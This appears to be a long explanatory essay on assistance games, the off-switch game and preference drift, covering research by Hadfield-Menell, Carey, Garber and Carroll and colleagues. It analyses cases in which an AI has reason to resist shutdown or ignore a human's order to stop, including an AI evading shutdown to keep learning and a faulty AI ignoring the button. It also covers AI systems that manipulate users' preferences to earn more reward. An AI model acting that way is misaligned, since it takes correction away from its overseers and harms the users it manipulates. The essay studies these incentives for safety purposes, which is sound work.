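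In this game, Rob learns to interpret Alice's button presses. He may come to know exactly what to book for each button and still not know which one she will press tomorrow. Her preferences can change arbitrarily from round to round, so earlier ones may not help him predict the next, and he needs to see her action in every round. With three possible preferences and only two buttons, he may remain uncertain about her preference even after she presses one.

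Assistants may not need to watch real people this closely. The regret measure compares Rob only with fixed ways of responding to the buttons, not with an assistant that predicts Alice's preference from her past ones. If she wants a quiet hotel on 95 of 100 trips, Rob can ignore the buttons, always book a quiet hotel and be right 95 times. How much he needs to observe her actions therefore depends on how predictable her preferences are, as in the drift model. The guarantee also assumes that Alice chooses her actions using the researchers' algorithm for the person's side, which few travellers would do.

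### Preferences that respond to the assistant

Nature fixes the preferences before play, so nothing Rob does can affect them, and the guarantee covers drift but not influence. In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let nature choose each preference based on everything that has happened so far. They prove that in some games regret then grows in proportion to T, whatever learning algorithm the players use.

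An example with three preferences and two buttons shows why. Suppose Rob earns 1 if he books the hotel that matches Alice's preference and 0 otherwise. To get a given preference right more than half the time, he must respond to at least one button by booking the matching hotel with a probability above one half. He can do this for only one hotel per button, since two probabilities above one half would add up to more than one. Two buttons therefore cover at most two of the three preferences, so Rob gets at least one preference right no more than half the time.

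In every round, Nature can work out that preference from the history of play, and chooses it. Alice and Rob then earn at most one half per round on average. In hindsight, at least one of the three preferences came up in no more than a third of the rounds, so a fixed code that ignored it would have earned at least two thirds per round on average. The difference is at least one sixth per round, however long they play. When the person has M possible actions and more than M possible preferences, the difference is at least (M − 1)/(2M + 2) per round, a bound that approaches one half as M grows.

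Alice may tire of whatever hotel she had last time. Her preferences would then change in response to Rob's bookings, but in a regular way that he could learn, not in whatever way would defeat him. The proof shows that no algorithm can cope with every possible kind of response, but it doesn't establish which kinds an assistant could handle.

Regret is also a doubtful measure once preferences respond to the assistant. It compares what Rob earned with what other policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. But if his bookings affect what Alice wants, other policies would have led to a different sequence, so regret compares his results with results that could not have happened.

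### When a learner stops checking

In the drift model, Rob gets a new observation on every trip without giving anything up for it. In practice, what an AI observes often depends on what it does. For example, Rob learns little from a night in a large hotel about how Alice now feels about guesthouses. Economists have studied this problem mostly in sellers, who learn about demand only through the prices they charge. Sellers can learn from trying an unusual price, but they may lose money by doing so.

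Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, analyse a monopolist whose demand curve switches at random between two possibilities. The seller knows how likely the switches are but not which curve currently applies. They find two very different kinds of optimal behaviour, depending on how heavily the seller discounts the future and how often demand switches. In one, the seller experiments with extreme prices and tracks demand well. In the other, it experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly and eventually becomes "trapped" in part of the available price range. A small change in the discount rate or switching rate can abruptly shift the best policy from one kind to the other.

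The trapped seller is acting rationally, because an experiment costs money now and pays off only through better prices later. It is worth little if the seller cares mainly about the present or if demand will soon switch again, so more frequent change can make learning less worthwhile. In *Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly*, a paper on two competing firms, Keller and Rady find that experimentation is most likely when the environment changes often, but not too often. A firm in an unchanging market could learn what it needed and stop experimenting, while in a market that changed constantly its findings would be out of date before it could use them.

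Even very slow change can keep a learner making mistakes. In *Learning about Variable Demand in the Long Run*, Rustichini and Wolinsky (1992) study a monopolist whose demand hardly ever changes. They show that if the seller discounts the future at all, the probability that it charges a different price than a fully informed seller would stays well above zero, even as the rate of change becomes negligible. A likely reason is that a seller who expects few changes seldom checks for them. If demand changed once in 1,000 days and the seller took 300 days to notice, its prices would be out of date 30% of the time.

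With a small change to the drift model, an AI could rationally remain uncertain and never ask. Suppose that Alice's θ tends to return to a long-run average that Rob already knows. Half of any deviation remains on the next trip, and each trip adds a new random step of variance 1. If Rob never asks, his variance levels off at 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33. Suppose his loss on each trip is the squared error of his estimate, and asking gives him an exact answer. Asking once then reduces his expected loss by 1.33 on this trip, 0.33 on the next, 0.08 on the one after that, and about 1.78 in total. If the penalty for asking is greater than 1.78, Rob will never ask, although he will always be uncertain. In the original model, his variance would keep growing until asking was worth almost any penalty. Whether Rob eventually asks therefore depends on whether Alice's preferences drift without limit or keep returning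 to a familiar range.

An AI may also stop learning by accident. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) study decision-makers who always act as if their current best estimate were correct. For example, a doctor who wrongly concludes that a drug has no effect might set the dose to zero. The patients' results would then contain no information about the drug, so the doctor would have no reason to change the estimate. Keskin and Zeevi prove that a learner of this kind can settle permanently on a wrong estimate in much the same way.

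Keskin and Zeevi prove that fluctuations in the unknown quantity are not enough to free such a learner from the trap. If the drug's effect changes while the dose is zero, the doctor sees no sign of it. In their model, drift frees the learner if the true value moves away from the uninformative point faster than a critical rate. The learner can also escape by basing its estimates on a limited window of past data and adjusting the window's length as it goes. Keskin and Zeevi show that this method avoids the trap in a fairly wide range of fixed and changing environments, and that it tracks slow changes well without deliberate experiments.

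## Whether renewed uncertainty gives the AI a reason to defer

Drift can keep Rob uncertain about what Alice wants, but uncertainty alone does not make him ask. The trapped seller never became certain about demand either, and still stopped experimenting. For changing preferences to give Rob a lasting reason to let Alice stop him, five things have to be true:

1. Alice's preferences keep changing in ways that Rob cannot foresee.
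2. Alice knows of a change before Rob does.
3. When she tells him to stop, the order conveys what she knows.
4. Rob cannot get the same information more cheaply by watching her while he acts.
5. Rob has a sound model of how her preferences drift.

How much each of these matters depends on what deferring is worth to Rob in the first place.

### The value of asking

Suppose Rob's belief about the value of a booking, U, is a normal distribution with a mean μ above zero and a standard deviation σ. If he doesn't ask, he books and expects μ. If he asks and Alice answers rationally, he books only when U is positive, so asking gains him the losses that her refusals prevent. Write U as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Alice refuses when Z is below −μ/σ, and averaging −(μ + σZ) over that range, with zero everywhere else, gives

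gain = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that Alice refuses. The first part of the formula is the benefit of Alice refusing when the booking is bad for her. The second is what Rob would lose if refusals came at random, like the lightning bolt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula, with the same two parts, that also covers people who make mistakes.

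In the original hotel example, the mean was 10 points and the standard deviation was about 29. A normally distributed belief with those values gives a gain of about 7 points, close to the 8 from the uniform belief. The drift model leaves Rob much less uncertain. With the same mean (μ = 1 in units of ten points) and the variances from the previous section, the gains are as follows.

| Rob's observations | When he decides | Typical error | Gain from asking |
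|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Before the latest observation | 16 points | 0.26 (2.6 points) |
| Noisy | After it | 12.5 points | 0.15 (1.5 points) |
| Precise | Before the latest observation | 10 points | 0.09 (0.9 points) |
| Precise | After it | 2 points | Under 0.0000001 |

If Rob can observe Alice's preferences precisely, asking her about them is useful when they may have changed since he last looked, but has almost no value once he has looked again. Deferring to her therefore helps only between a change and his detection of it. These periods recur if her preferences keep drifting, and if his observations are noisy, his uncertainty never fully goes away.

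The gain also depends heavily on how good Rob thinks the booking is. If he expects it to be worth 50 points instead of 10, asking gains him only 0.004 points, even before a noisy observation. So Rob has a reason to ask about close calls but hardly any to ask about actions he thinks are clearly good. This is a serious weakness, because people most need an off switch when an AI is confident and wrong.

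### Whether Alice's changes surprise Rob

The unforeseen part of each change keeps Rob uncertain, but he may still have almost no reason to ask. If he can foresee 90% of the variance of each step and observes precisely, the gain from asking before an observation falls from 0.9 points to 0.003, because a hotel with an expected value of 10 is then very unlikely to be bad for her. He would still gain about 1.4 points by asking about a hotel with an expected value of zero.

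Sudden changes give Rob a better reason to ask about actions he is confident in. Suppose he knows that Alice valued the hotel at 50 on her last trip, and that there is a 1% chance that her preference has since jumped, typically by 100 points. Asking is then worth about 0.2 points, fifty times as much as under steady drift with noisy observations. This gain is still small enough that a modest penalty for interrupting her would cancel it. But it grows with the stakes. If every value in the example were a thousand times larger, asking would be worth about 200. An AI that expects rare, large changes of mind therefore has more reason to check its most consequential plans than one that expects only small, steady changes.

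### Whether Alice knows first

Alice would usually seem to be the first to know when her preferences change, since she lives with them. But she may tire of large hotels too slowly to notice, and Rob may foresee how a baby will change her taste for travel before she does. Even then, she doesn't need to know that her preferences have changed, as long as she reacts correctly when Rob shows her a particular booking.

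Cases are harder when Alice and Rob each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies these cases with a version of the off-switch game in which the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

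| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. So an AI that completely shares her goals and knows she is perfectly rational still acts without asking her half the time.

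Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side's information adds nothing to what the other side has, the better-informed side can make every decision without any loss. If Alice's preferences have changed and Rob knows nothing that she doesn't, he can always leave the decision to her. Once he has detected the change and read the hotel's reviews as well, he can make every decision himself.

Garber and colleagues show by counterexample that telling the person more or the AI less doesn't always make the AI defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI asks about all code when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, it stops asking about one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge allows a better division of labour in which she decides less. These constructed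 examples don't show how often the effect would arise in practice.

### What an order to stop conveys

An order to stop is informative only if a person is more likely to give it when the action is bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. In their model, an AI that is certain about a person's preferences will wait for her decision only if it thinks she is perfectly rational.

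Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief the AI might have and any pattern of human mistakes. When the alternative is to act at once, deferring is better if

Pr(bad) × Pr(she refuses, if bad) × average harm > Pr(good) × Pr(she refuses, if good) × average benefit

The left side is the harm that Alice's correct refusals prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost through her mistaken refusals. In the original hotel example, if Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e* whether the booking is good or bad, the condition is 8(1 − *e*) > 18*e*, so asking is worthwhile as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

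The more confident Rob, who puts the value between −10 and 90, tolerates far less error. He asks Alice only if 0.5(1 − *e*) > 40.5*e*, where *e* is the error rate, so Neth calculates that he stops asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. Neth points out that a sufficiently confident Rob would refuse to defer at any error rate above zero. Errors could come from a bad phone line, but Alice might also lie, deceive herself, or answer strategically, and these problems are harder to fix.

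Drift helps preserve Rob's reason to defer because it limits his confidence. In the drift model with a mean of 10 points, he can tolerate an error rate from Alice of up to 17% before a noisy observation and 12% after it. With precise observations, the limit is 7% beforehand and practically zero afterwards. People in the kidney-allocation study departed from their own most common answer to a hypothetical choice 6–20% of the time. If Alice errs mostly on close calls, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model of a fallible person, her mistakes do little harm and Rob can tolerate more of them. Even so, ordinary inconsistency is large enough to determine whether asking her is worthwhile.

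Neth also distinguishes listening to Alice from obeying her. If the confident Rob thinks she is wrong 2% of the time, obeying her answer is worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 he expects from booking at once. Listening and then deciding for himself is worth exactly 40, because he will book regardless of her answer. Good's theorem shows only that listening will not make Rob worse off on average. It does not cover obeying her, which removes his option to book after she refuses.

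The AI may not want to listen to humans. As a precaution, designers might build it to give extra weight to the worst case, but Neth notes that such agents sometimes avoid free information because it might mislead them. Good's theorem also requires the AI to be certain that it will update by conditionalization. A realistic AI can't be certain of this, because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general.

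*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, an assistance-game AI will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the person observes. In the proof, the AI shuts down because it can work out for itself that a vigilant person would want it to. The proof is little help here because the case for deference under drift depends on Alice having noticed something that Rob has not.

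### Watching instead of asking

The main objection to the argument is that Rob may be able to learn of changes without giving Alice any say. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this objection as a choice among policies. An AI with three candidate utility functions has begun to pursue one when it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It concludes that it has picked the wrong one and that the other two are equally likely. It can now pursue any one of the three, pursue the average of the remaining two, or shut down and leave matters to people, who know which is right. It may well shut down, even if it thinks people are worse than it is at getting what they want.

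But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, keep learning, and then pursue the right function. If it is more capable than people, it will usually expect this to turn out better.

Rob can still follow a version of this policy when Alice's preferences drift. He can never finish gathering evidence, but he can avoid being stopped and keep watching her indefinitely. If his observations are precise, her permission adds practically nothing to what he has seen, so he has no reason to defer even though he never becomes fully updated. Drift gives him a reason to defer only if Alice keeps knowing things that he can't readily observe.

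Arbital considers whether designers could keep the AI deferring to people by making it believe that it can't learn the right utility function from their behaviour. But the AI defers only because it expects people to act well by their own preferences. If their actions do reflect their preferences, the AI can learn from watching them, and if they don't, it can't learn anything from an order to stop either.

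Asking can still be better than watching, for two reasons. First, some of Alice's preferences don't show in anything she does until someone asks her, such as her view of where her pension fund invests. Second, watching often means acting first and seeing how she reacts. If Rob books the wrong hotel, she has one bad night and he learns from it, but if he sells her house, her reaction comes too late. Neth repeats an example of Russell's in which an AI plans to stop climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange. The AI could learn little from people's past behaviour about how they would feel under an orange sky, and if it carried out the plan to find out, it couldn't undo the change.

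The AI has the strongest reason to ask the person when an action is new and irreversible, but after a good question it may no longer need to defer. Garber and colleagues show that if the person can tell the AI everything she has observed, the AI never needs to defer to her. Once she has explained exactly what has changed, the AI can go back to acting on its own.

Between changes, Rob is in much the same position as an AI with a fixed goal. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that regards its objective as settled will treat the possibility of a human override only as a drawback. This holds even if the objective is people's welfare, because the agent can make people less likely to use their veto without harming them. The argument is theoretical, and people disagree about how many real systems have settled goals.

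Clark uses "settled" to mean that the agent doubts neither its goal nor its ability to carry it out. An agent that doubts its own competence could value correction even if it knew exactly what people wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a person may also know a crucial fact about the world that the AI doesn't. For example, Alice may know that the hotel is next to a building site. These reasons to defer don't depend on her preferences changing or on Rob being uncertain about them.

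### An AI that assumes people don't change

So far, Rob has known that Alice's preferences drift. If he instead assumes they are fixed, he gives each new observation less weight than the last. After 100 observations, the next one gets a weight of 1/101, or about 1%, compared with 39% if he models the drift correctly (with q = 1 and r = 4). Suppose Alice valued large hotels at 50 points throughout those 100 trips and now values them at −50.

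| Observations since the change | Estimate if Rob assumes no drift | Estimate if Rob models drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 49 | 11 |
| 2 | 48 | −13 |
| 100 | 0 | −50 |

Rob turns against large hotels after two observations if he models drift in the human's preferences. Otherwise he needs 100 observations, and until then he treats her change of mind as a series of errors.

He also doesn't realize that he should ask. If his average puts a hotel at 10 points, he believes that asking is worth practically nothing. But if Alice's preferences have been drifting all along, his typical error is 57 points, and asking would be worth about 18. More data makes this worse. After 400 trips, his typical error is about twice as large as after 100, but he thinks it has halved.

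Carey (2017) makes a broader form of this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, arguing that an off switch should work even if the designers have made mistakes, and showing how easily a mistake can remove an AI's reason to obey. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In one of the paper's games, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because it calculates that the action is always worth at least 2.

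The fault and the bad value of θ coincide 5% of the time, causing an average loss of 2.5 per game, which exceeds the possible gains from all the other cases combined. A shutdown button doesn't help, since the faulty AI has no reason to respond to it. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order lets the person guarantee herself an average of 0.9, but only if the AI can't avoid the situations in which the button works.

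Carey then tries rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the AI shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and achieves nothing. If the reward equals what it would otherwise have received, small incentives determine its behaviour. It accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, and avoids the button if doing so brings a slight benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

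The theorems about deference assume that the AI's beliefs about θ are correct given its evidence, so they don't apply to these games. Carey's examples use a reversed sign and keep θ static, but the same objection applies to an AI that wrongly takes θ to be static. Its beliefs are wrong, further evidence does not correct them, and it is confident enough to ignore the person who could correct them.

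One precaution would be to give the AI a model that is too complex rather than too simple. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model omits something that matters to the person, and more obedient when its model includes irrelevant features. A robot with irrelevant features in its model still serves the person better than one that obeys blindly. If this carries over to drift, designers who are unsure whether people change should assume that they do. If q were set too high, Rob would overreact to noise and ask more often than necessary, but that is safer than asking too rarely.

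*Should Robots be Obedient?* also proposes a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot follows orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps deferring. Carey shows that other errors can defeat the test. Someone might repeatedly choose the better of two actions that the AI can't tell apart. The AI would judge its predictions perfect, then choose the worse action every time. Drift could also defeat the test if Alice's preferences stayed the same during the trial and changed afterward.

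Carey concludes that designers need a small, simple shutdown module that they can verify independently of the rest of the system. The module would have to be able to override the AI's actions, and the AI would need some small incentive to keep it intact, even if the designers got the reward function or the prior wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not present one. With such a module, people could stop an AI whether or not it understood that their preferences change.

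### Whether fully updated deference is a serious objection

Some defenders of assistance games think that fully updated deference is a weak objection. Suppose the AI reasons well and gives the person's true reward function some probability from the start. If it concludes after seeing all the evidence that shutting down would be bad for her, it is probably right, and she should be glad that it carried on. If it is wrong, either its starting beliefs excluded the truth or it reasons badly. On this view, the real problems are bad starting beliefs and competitive pressure to build AIs that act effectively rather than seek the truth. Both would be problems for almost any approach to alignment.

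Critics answer that this sets aside the difficulty that made people want an off switch. Nobody knows how to write a procedure that would infer a person's real preferences, even from unlimited data about her behaviour, because it would also need a correct account of how she makes mistakes. Researchers hoped that an AI willing to accept correction would let them avoid solving that problem. If the AI accepts correction only once they have solved it, uncertainty about preferences does not let them avoid it. Neth makes a similar point about starting beliefs. The off-switch game was supposed to protect people from a badly specified reward function, but it appears to require a well-specified prior, which may be just as hard to write.

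Defenders can still say that AIs will not finish learning for a long time, and that a good enough account of human error would make them safe to use in the meantime. Preference drift supports this only in part. It keeps Rob uncertain indefinitely about what Alice currently wants, but it doesn't delay him in settling on how to infer her preferences from her words and choices. If he has concluded that she always understates how much she enjoys large hotels, he will discount each new refusal in the same way, however often her preferences change.

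### Preferences Alice doesn't have yet

Alice can tell Rob what she wants now, but many of his decisions will affect her later, when she may want something else. The natural response is to keep options open, a preference for flexibility that the economist David Kreps analysed in 1979. He showed that someone who never minds having extra options, and who satisfies one further consistency condition, chooses among sets of options as though she were uncertain about her own future tastes.

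Rob can use the same formula as before to calculate what flexibility is worth. Suppose he expects a hotel to be worth 10 points to Alice on a later trip, and can book it with or without the right to cancel. With noisy observations, the right to cancel is worth 2.6 points for the next trip and about 9 points for one ten trips from now, because her preference has more time to drift. An AI that expects people to change should therefore favour reversible actions, and more strongly the longer the effects last.

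Flexibility differs from deference, even though the calculation gives them the same value. The formula assumes that someone cancels the booking when it has become bad for Alice, no matter who does it. If Rob can see that she no longer wants the hotel, he can cancel it himself.

Keeping Alice's options open can conflict with obeying her. If she asks Rob to book a cheap ten-year hotel package that she can't cancel, he may refuse because she is likely to change her mind. He would be protecting her future self from her present self, even though only her present self can give him orders.

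The same conflict can affect the off switch. Suppose that large hotels are currently worth −10 points to Alice and she tells Rob to stop booking them. If he observes her preference precisely, he does best by obeying for this trip. But nine trips from now, her preference will typically have moved by 30 points up or down, and being able to offer her a large hotel then is worth about 7.6 points on average. He loses little by stopping now if she can switch him back on whenever she likes, but if the shutdown is permanent, the chance that she will later want large hotels gives him a reason to resist it.

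## Why an AI may gain from changing what people want

So far, Rob has only had to cope with changes in Alice's preferences. But if designers train him to earn good ratings from her, he can raise those ratings either by finding hotels that suit her better or by changing her preferences to fit the hotels he books.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that changes what its user wants. A woman with health problems asks it to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits, so it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, though the outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

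### A model in which the reward function can change

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the AI observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) lets it change. The model has five parts:

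- a set of states, S
- a set of possible values of the preference parameter, Θ
- a set of actions for the AI, A
- a transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and next preference parameter
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ in Θ

The AI's influence enters through the transition function, because the next θ can depend on the AI's action.

Here θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects how she rates what happens, including her beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues treat her reward function as whatever the best available method of learning rewards would produce if applied to her at that moment. If the method can't separate a new taste from a bad mood or a false belief, all three count as changes in the reward function. The model therefore doesn't require anyone to distinguish between discovery, drift and changed circumstances,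 but it also doesn't help them do so.

Each reward function can also rate what happens while the person has a different θ. For example, Alice can object today to a future in which Rob has manipulated her and she is happy about it.

The baseline for influence is again the AI doing nothing, which the researchers call the inaction policy. The probabilities of all the paths her preferences could take under that policy are their natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

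P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

Under this definition, Rob can influence Alice by keeping her preferences the same. For example, he has influenced her if she would have tired of large hotels by October but his careful choices keep her fond of them. The definition also includes welcome influence, such as a tutor's or a therapist's.

An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person's preferences. If even one optimal policy leaves her preferences to evolve naturally, there is no incentive in this sense, though the AI might still adopt an optimal policy that does influence her. This definition includes accidental effects, which earlier definitions mostly left out. If designers rewarded an AI only for acting at random, its best policy would take no account of people, but the reward would still create an incentive to influence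 them if random actions happened to change what they wanted.

It can be hard to say what counts as inaction. A news recommender, for example, has to show its users something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems inevitably influence how people's preferences form. If so, designers can't expect a useful system to match the inaction policy exactly, and they must decide which departures are acceptable.

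### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one state of the world and two values of θ. Bob starts with his natural preferences, under which he doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural preferences.

Natural Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and the altered Bob rates it at 100. Carroll and colleagues call another example in the paper mathematically identical. If we use the values from that example, natural Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and altered Bob rates it at −100.

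The AI's objective is to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, with each action rated by Bob as he is at that step. The researchers call this real-time reward, and it is one of eight objectives that they compare:

real-time reward = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , over H steps

The planning horizon, H, is the number of steps. If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 at the first step, when natural Bob does the rating, and gains 100 at each later step, when altered Bob does.

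| Horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

The AI gets more total reward by influencing Bob if it plans over three or more steps. Altered Bob's highest rating is 100, while natural Bob's is only 10, so the AI can gain more by serving altered Bob. This incentive doesn't require the AI to care about conspiracy theories or have a view about what Bob should believe. If altered Bob rated conspiracy theories at only 10, the AI would never recover the reward it lost at the first step.

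According to Carroll and colleagues, anyone who concludes from these ratings that turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is best for him is assuming that ratings from different times can be added up, and that 100 points from altered Bob mean the same as 100 points from natural Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

If natural Bob minds the change so much, he could give a rating low enough to prevent it. A rating of −1,000 would prevent the change for horizons of up to 12 steps. But if natural Bob may adjust his ratings to get the outcome he wants, altered Bob may do the same, and each would keep adjusting his ratings to override the other's.

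Another of the paper's examples shows the problem of comparing ratings more clearly. A person rates being left alone at 5 and an intervention by the AI at 0. After an intervention, she rates everything 20 points higher, so being left alone is worth 25 and another intervention 20. Her old ratings return as soon as the AI leaves her alone. With either set of ratings, she prefers to be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while intervening nine times and stopping at the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The policy that earns the most real-time reward is therefore one she opposes both before and after her ratings change.

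Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this objective. Their designers usually treat engagement as the reward, and each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Such a system can exploit changes in users' preferences without explicitly modeling those preferences. Changes in users are part of how its environment responds to its actions, and training rewards whatever actions lead to more clicks, including those that work by changing users.

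### When influence pays in the long run

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It applies when a person has two possible reward functions, an original one (θ₀) and a changed one (θ₁), and only one particular action by the AI, taken in a state it can reach, turns the first into the second. The change must be permanent, and nothing in the model can happen by chance.

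Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an unlimited future, starting from state s and preference parameter θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁ the state just after the AI has changed the person. Theorem 1 requires that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change her. In words, the AI can earn a higher long-run average from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one. If so, then for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her.

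In the proof, the AI takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, changes the person, and then follows π. Anything it loses along the way is a fixed amount, while afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss. Because the model is finite, only finitely many policies leave the person alone, and one horizon is long enough for the AI to beat them all.

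For example, Rob might spend 20 trips getting Alice to like a hotel chain that always has rooms, losing 30 points per trip because she doesn't enjoy those bookings. If he then gains 2 more points per trip, he recovers the 600 points after 300 more trips. If he is planning for longer than that, he does better by changing her preferences, even though the improvement per trip is tiny.

The result in this example depends on how long Alice's new taste lasts and how much Rob values distant rewards. If the taste faded after ten trips, Rob would earn 20 points from it and never recover the 600. The sum also counts distant rewards as much as near ones. If Rob instead discounted each trip by 1% relative to the one before, 2 extra points on every trip forever would be worth at most 200 points today, so he would not change her taste.

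The theorem also assumes that Alice's preferences change only if Rob changes them, which excludes drift. It doesn't apply to Bob, who returns to his natural preferences whenever the AI does nothing, though the direct calculation shows that the AI still gains by influencing him. Finally, the theorem concerns optimal policies, and a real system might never discover the influence from which it would gain most, or might be unable to carry it out.

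In a conference abstract for the paper, Carroll and colleagues claimed that agents trained with current techniques "will systematically attempt" to make people's future preferences easier to satisfy. The theorem supports the weaker claim that, under its assumptions, a good enough optimiser with a long enough horizon would do so.

### How far ahead the AI plans

Influence often takes time to increase an AI's reward, so an obvious precaution is to make the AI plan only a few steps ahead. A shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence. If it takes 20 conversations to change a user's mind, a system that trains on episodes of ten conversations can never complete the change, so training can't reward it for doing so. A shorter horizon can also leave too little time to make up for the reward lost at the start, as with Bob when the AI plans only one or two steps ahead.

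But a system with a short horizon can also miss the later drawbacks of influencing users. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so they engage less later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the system gets 5 units of engagement from ordinary news and 8 from clickbait, but only 1 from a disillusioned user at the next step, whatever it shows her. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. One that looks two steps ahead can get 9 by starting with clickbait, or 13 by showing news first and clickbait second, so it starts with news.

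If the system's task ends at the second step, it shows the clickbait then, because it will never face the consequences. If it instead always plans two steps ahead from its current step, it makes the same plan again and keeps putting the clickbait off. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but they warn that this could make it worthwhile for the system to get users addicted.

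Some influence benefits the AI only at intermediate horizons. In another example, the AI must commit at the start to either doing nothing or influencing the person. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by one each step after that and eventually turning negative.

| Horizon | Influence | Do nothing |
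|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −20 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

In one example, influence is the better choice only at planning horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, artificial example, it is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. Designers therefore can't assume that a horizon that removes one kind of influence will remove another. A system that plans only a short way ahead may also be much less useful.

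Designers may not know how far ahead their system effectively plans. A recommender might choose one video at a time, picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, so its predictions cover everything the user does afterwards. When its designers deploy it, collect new data and retrain it, the predictions start to reflect how users respond to the system's own later choices, and it can then improve its choices again. Carroll and colleagues argue that this cycle is a form of reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning to maximise reward over time. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the best policy for the long-term measure, including any influence on users that increases it. They add that the effect in practice is unknown, because accurate predictions are hard to make, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter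 and reorder recommendations before showing them.

### When earlier and later preferences disagree

So far, Bob has rated each action using the reward function he had at the time. But either of his two reward functions can also be applied to the whole sequence. Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while altered Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop being one. The totals over three steps are as follows.

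| Who rates the actions | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, for all three steps | −300 | 30 |
| Altered Bob, for all three steps | 300 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal for every reward function the person could come to have. An AI that knew everything about Bob would still face this ambiguity, because knowing his two reward functions doesn't settle which one it should serve. The uncertainty in the earlier sections was about facts, such as what a hotel is worth to Alice, and Rob could reduce it by watching her or asking her.

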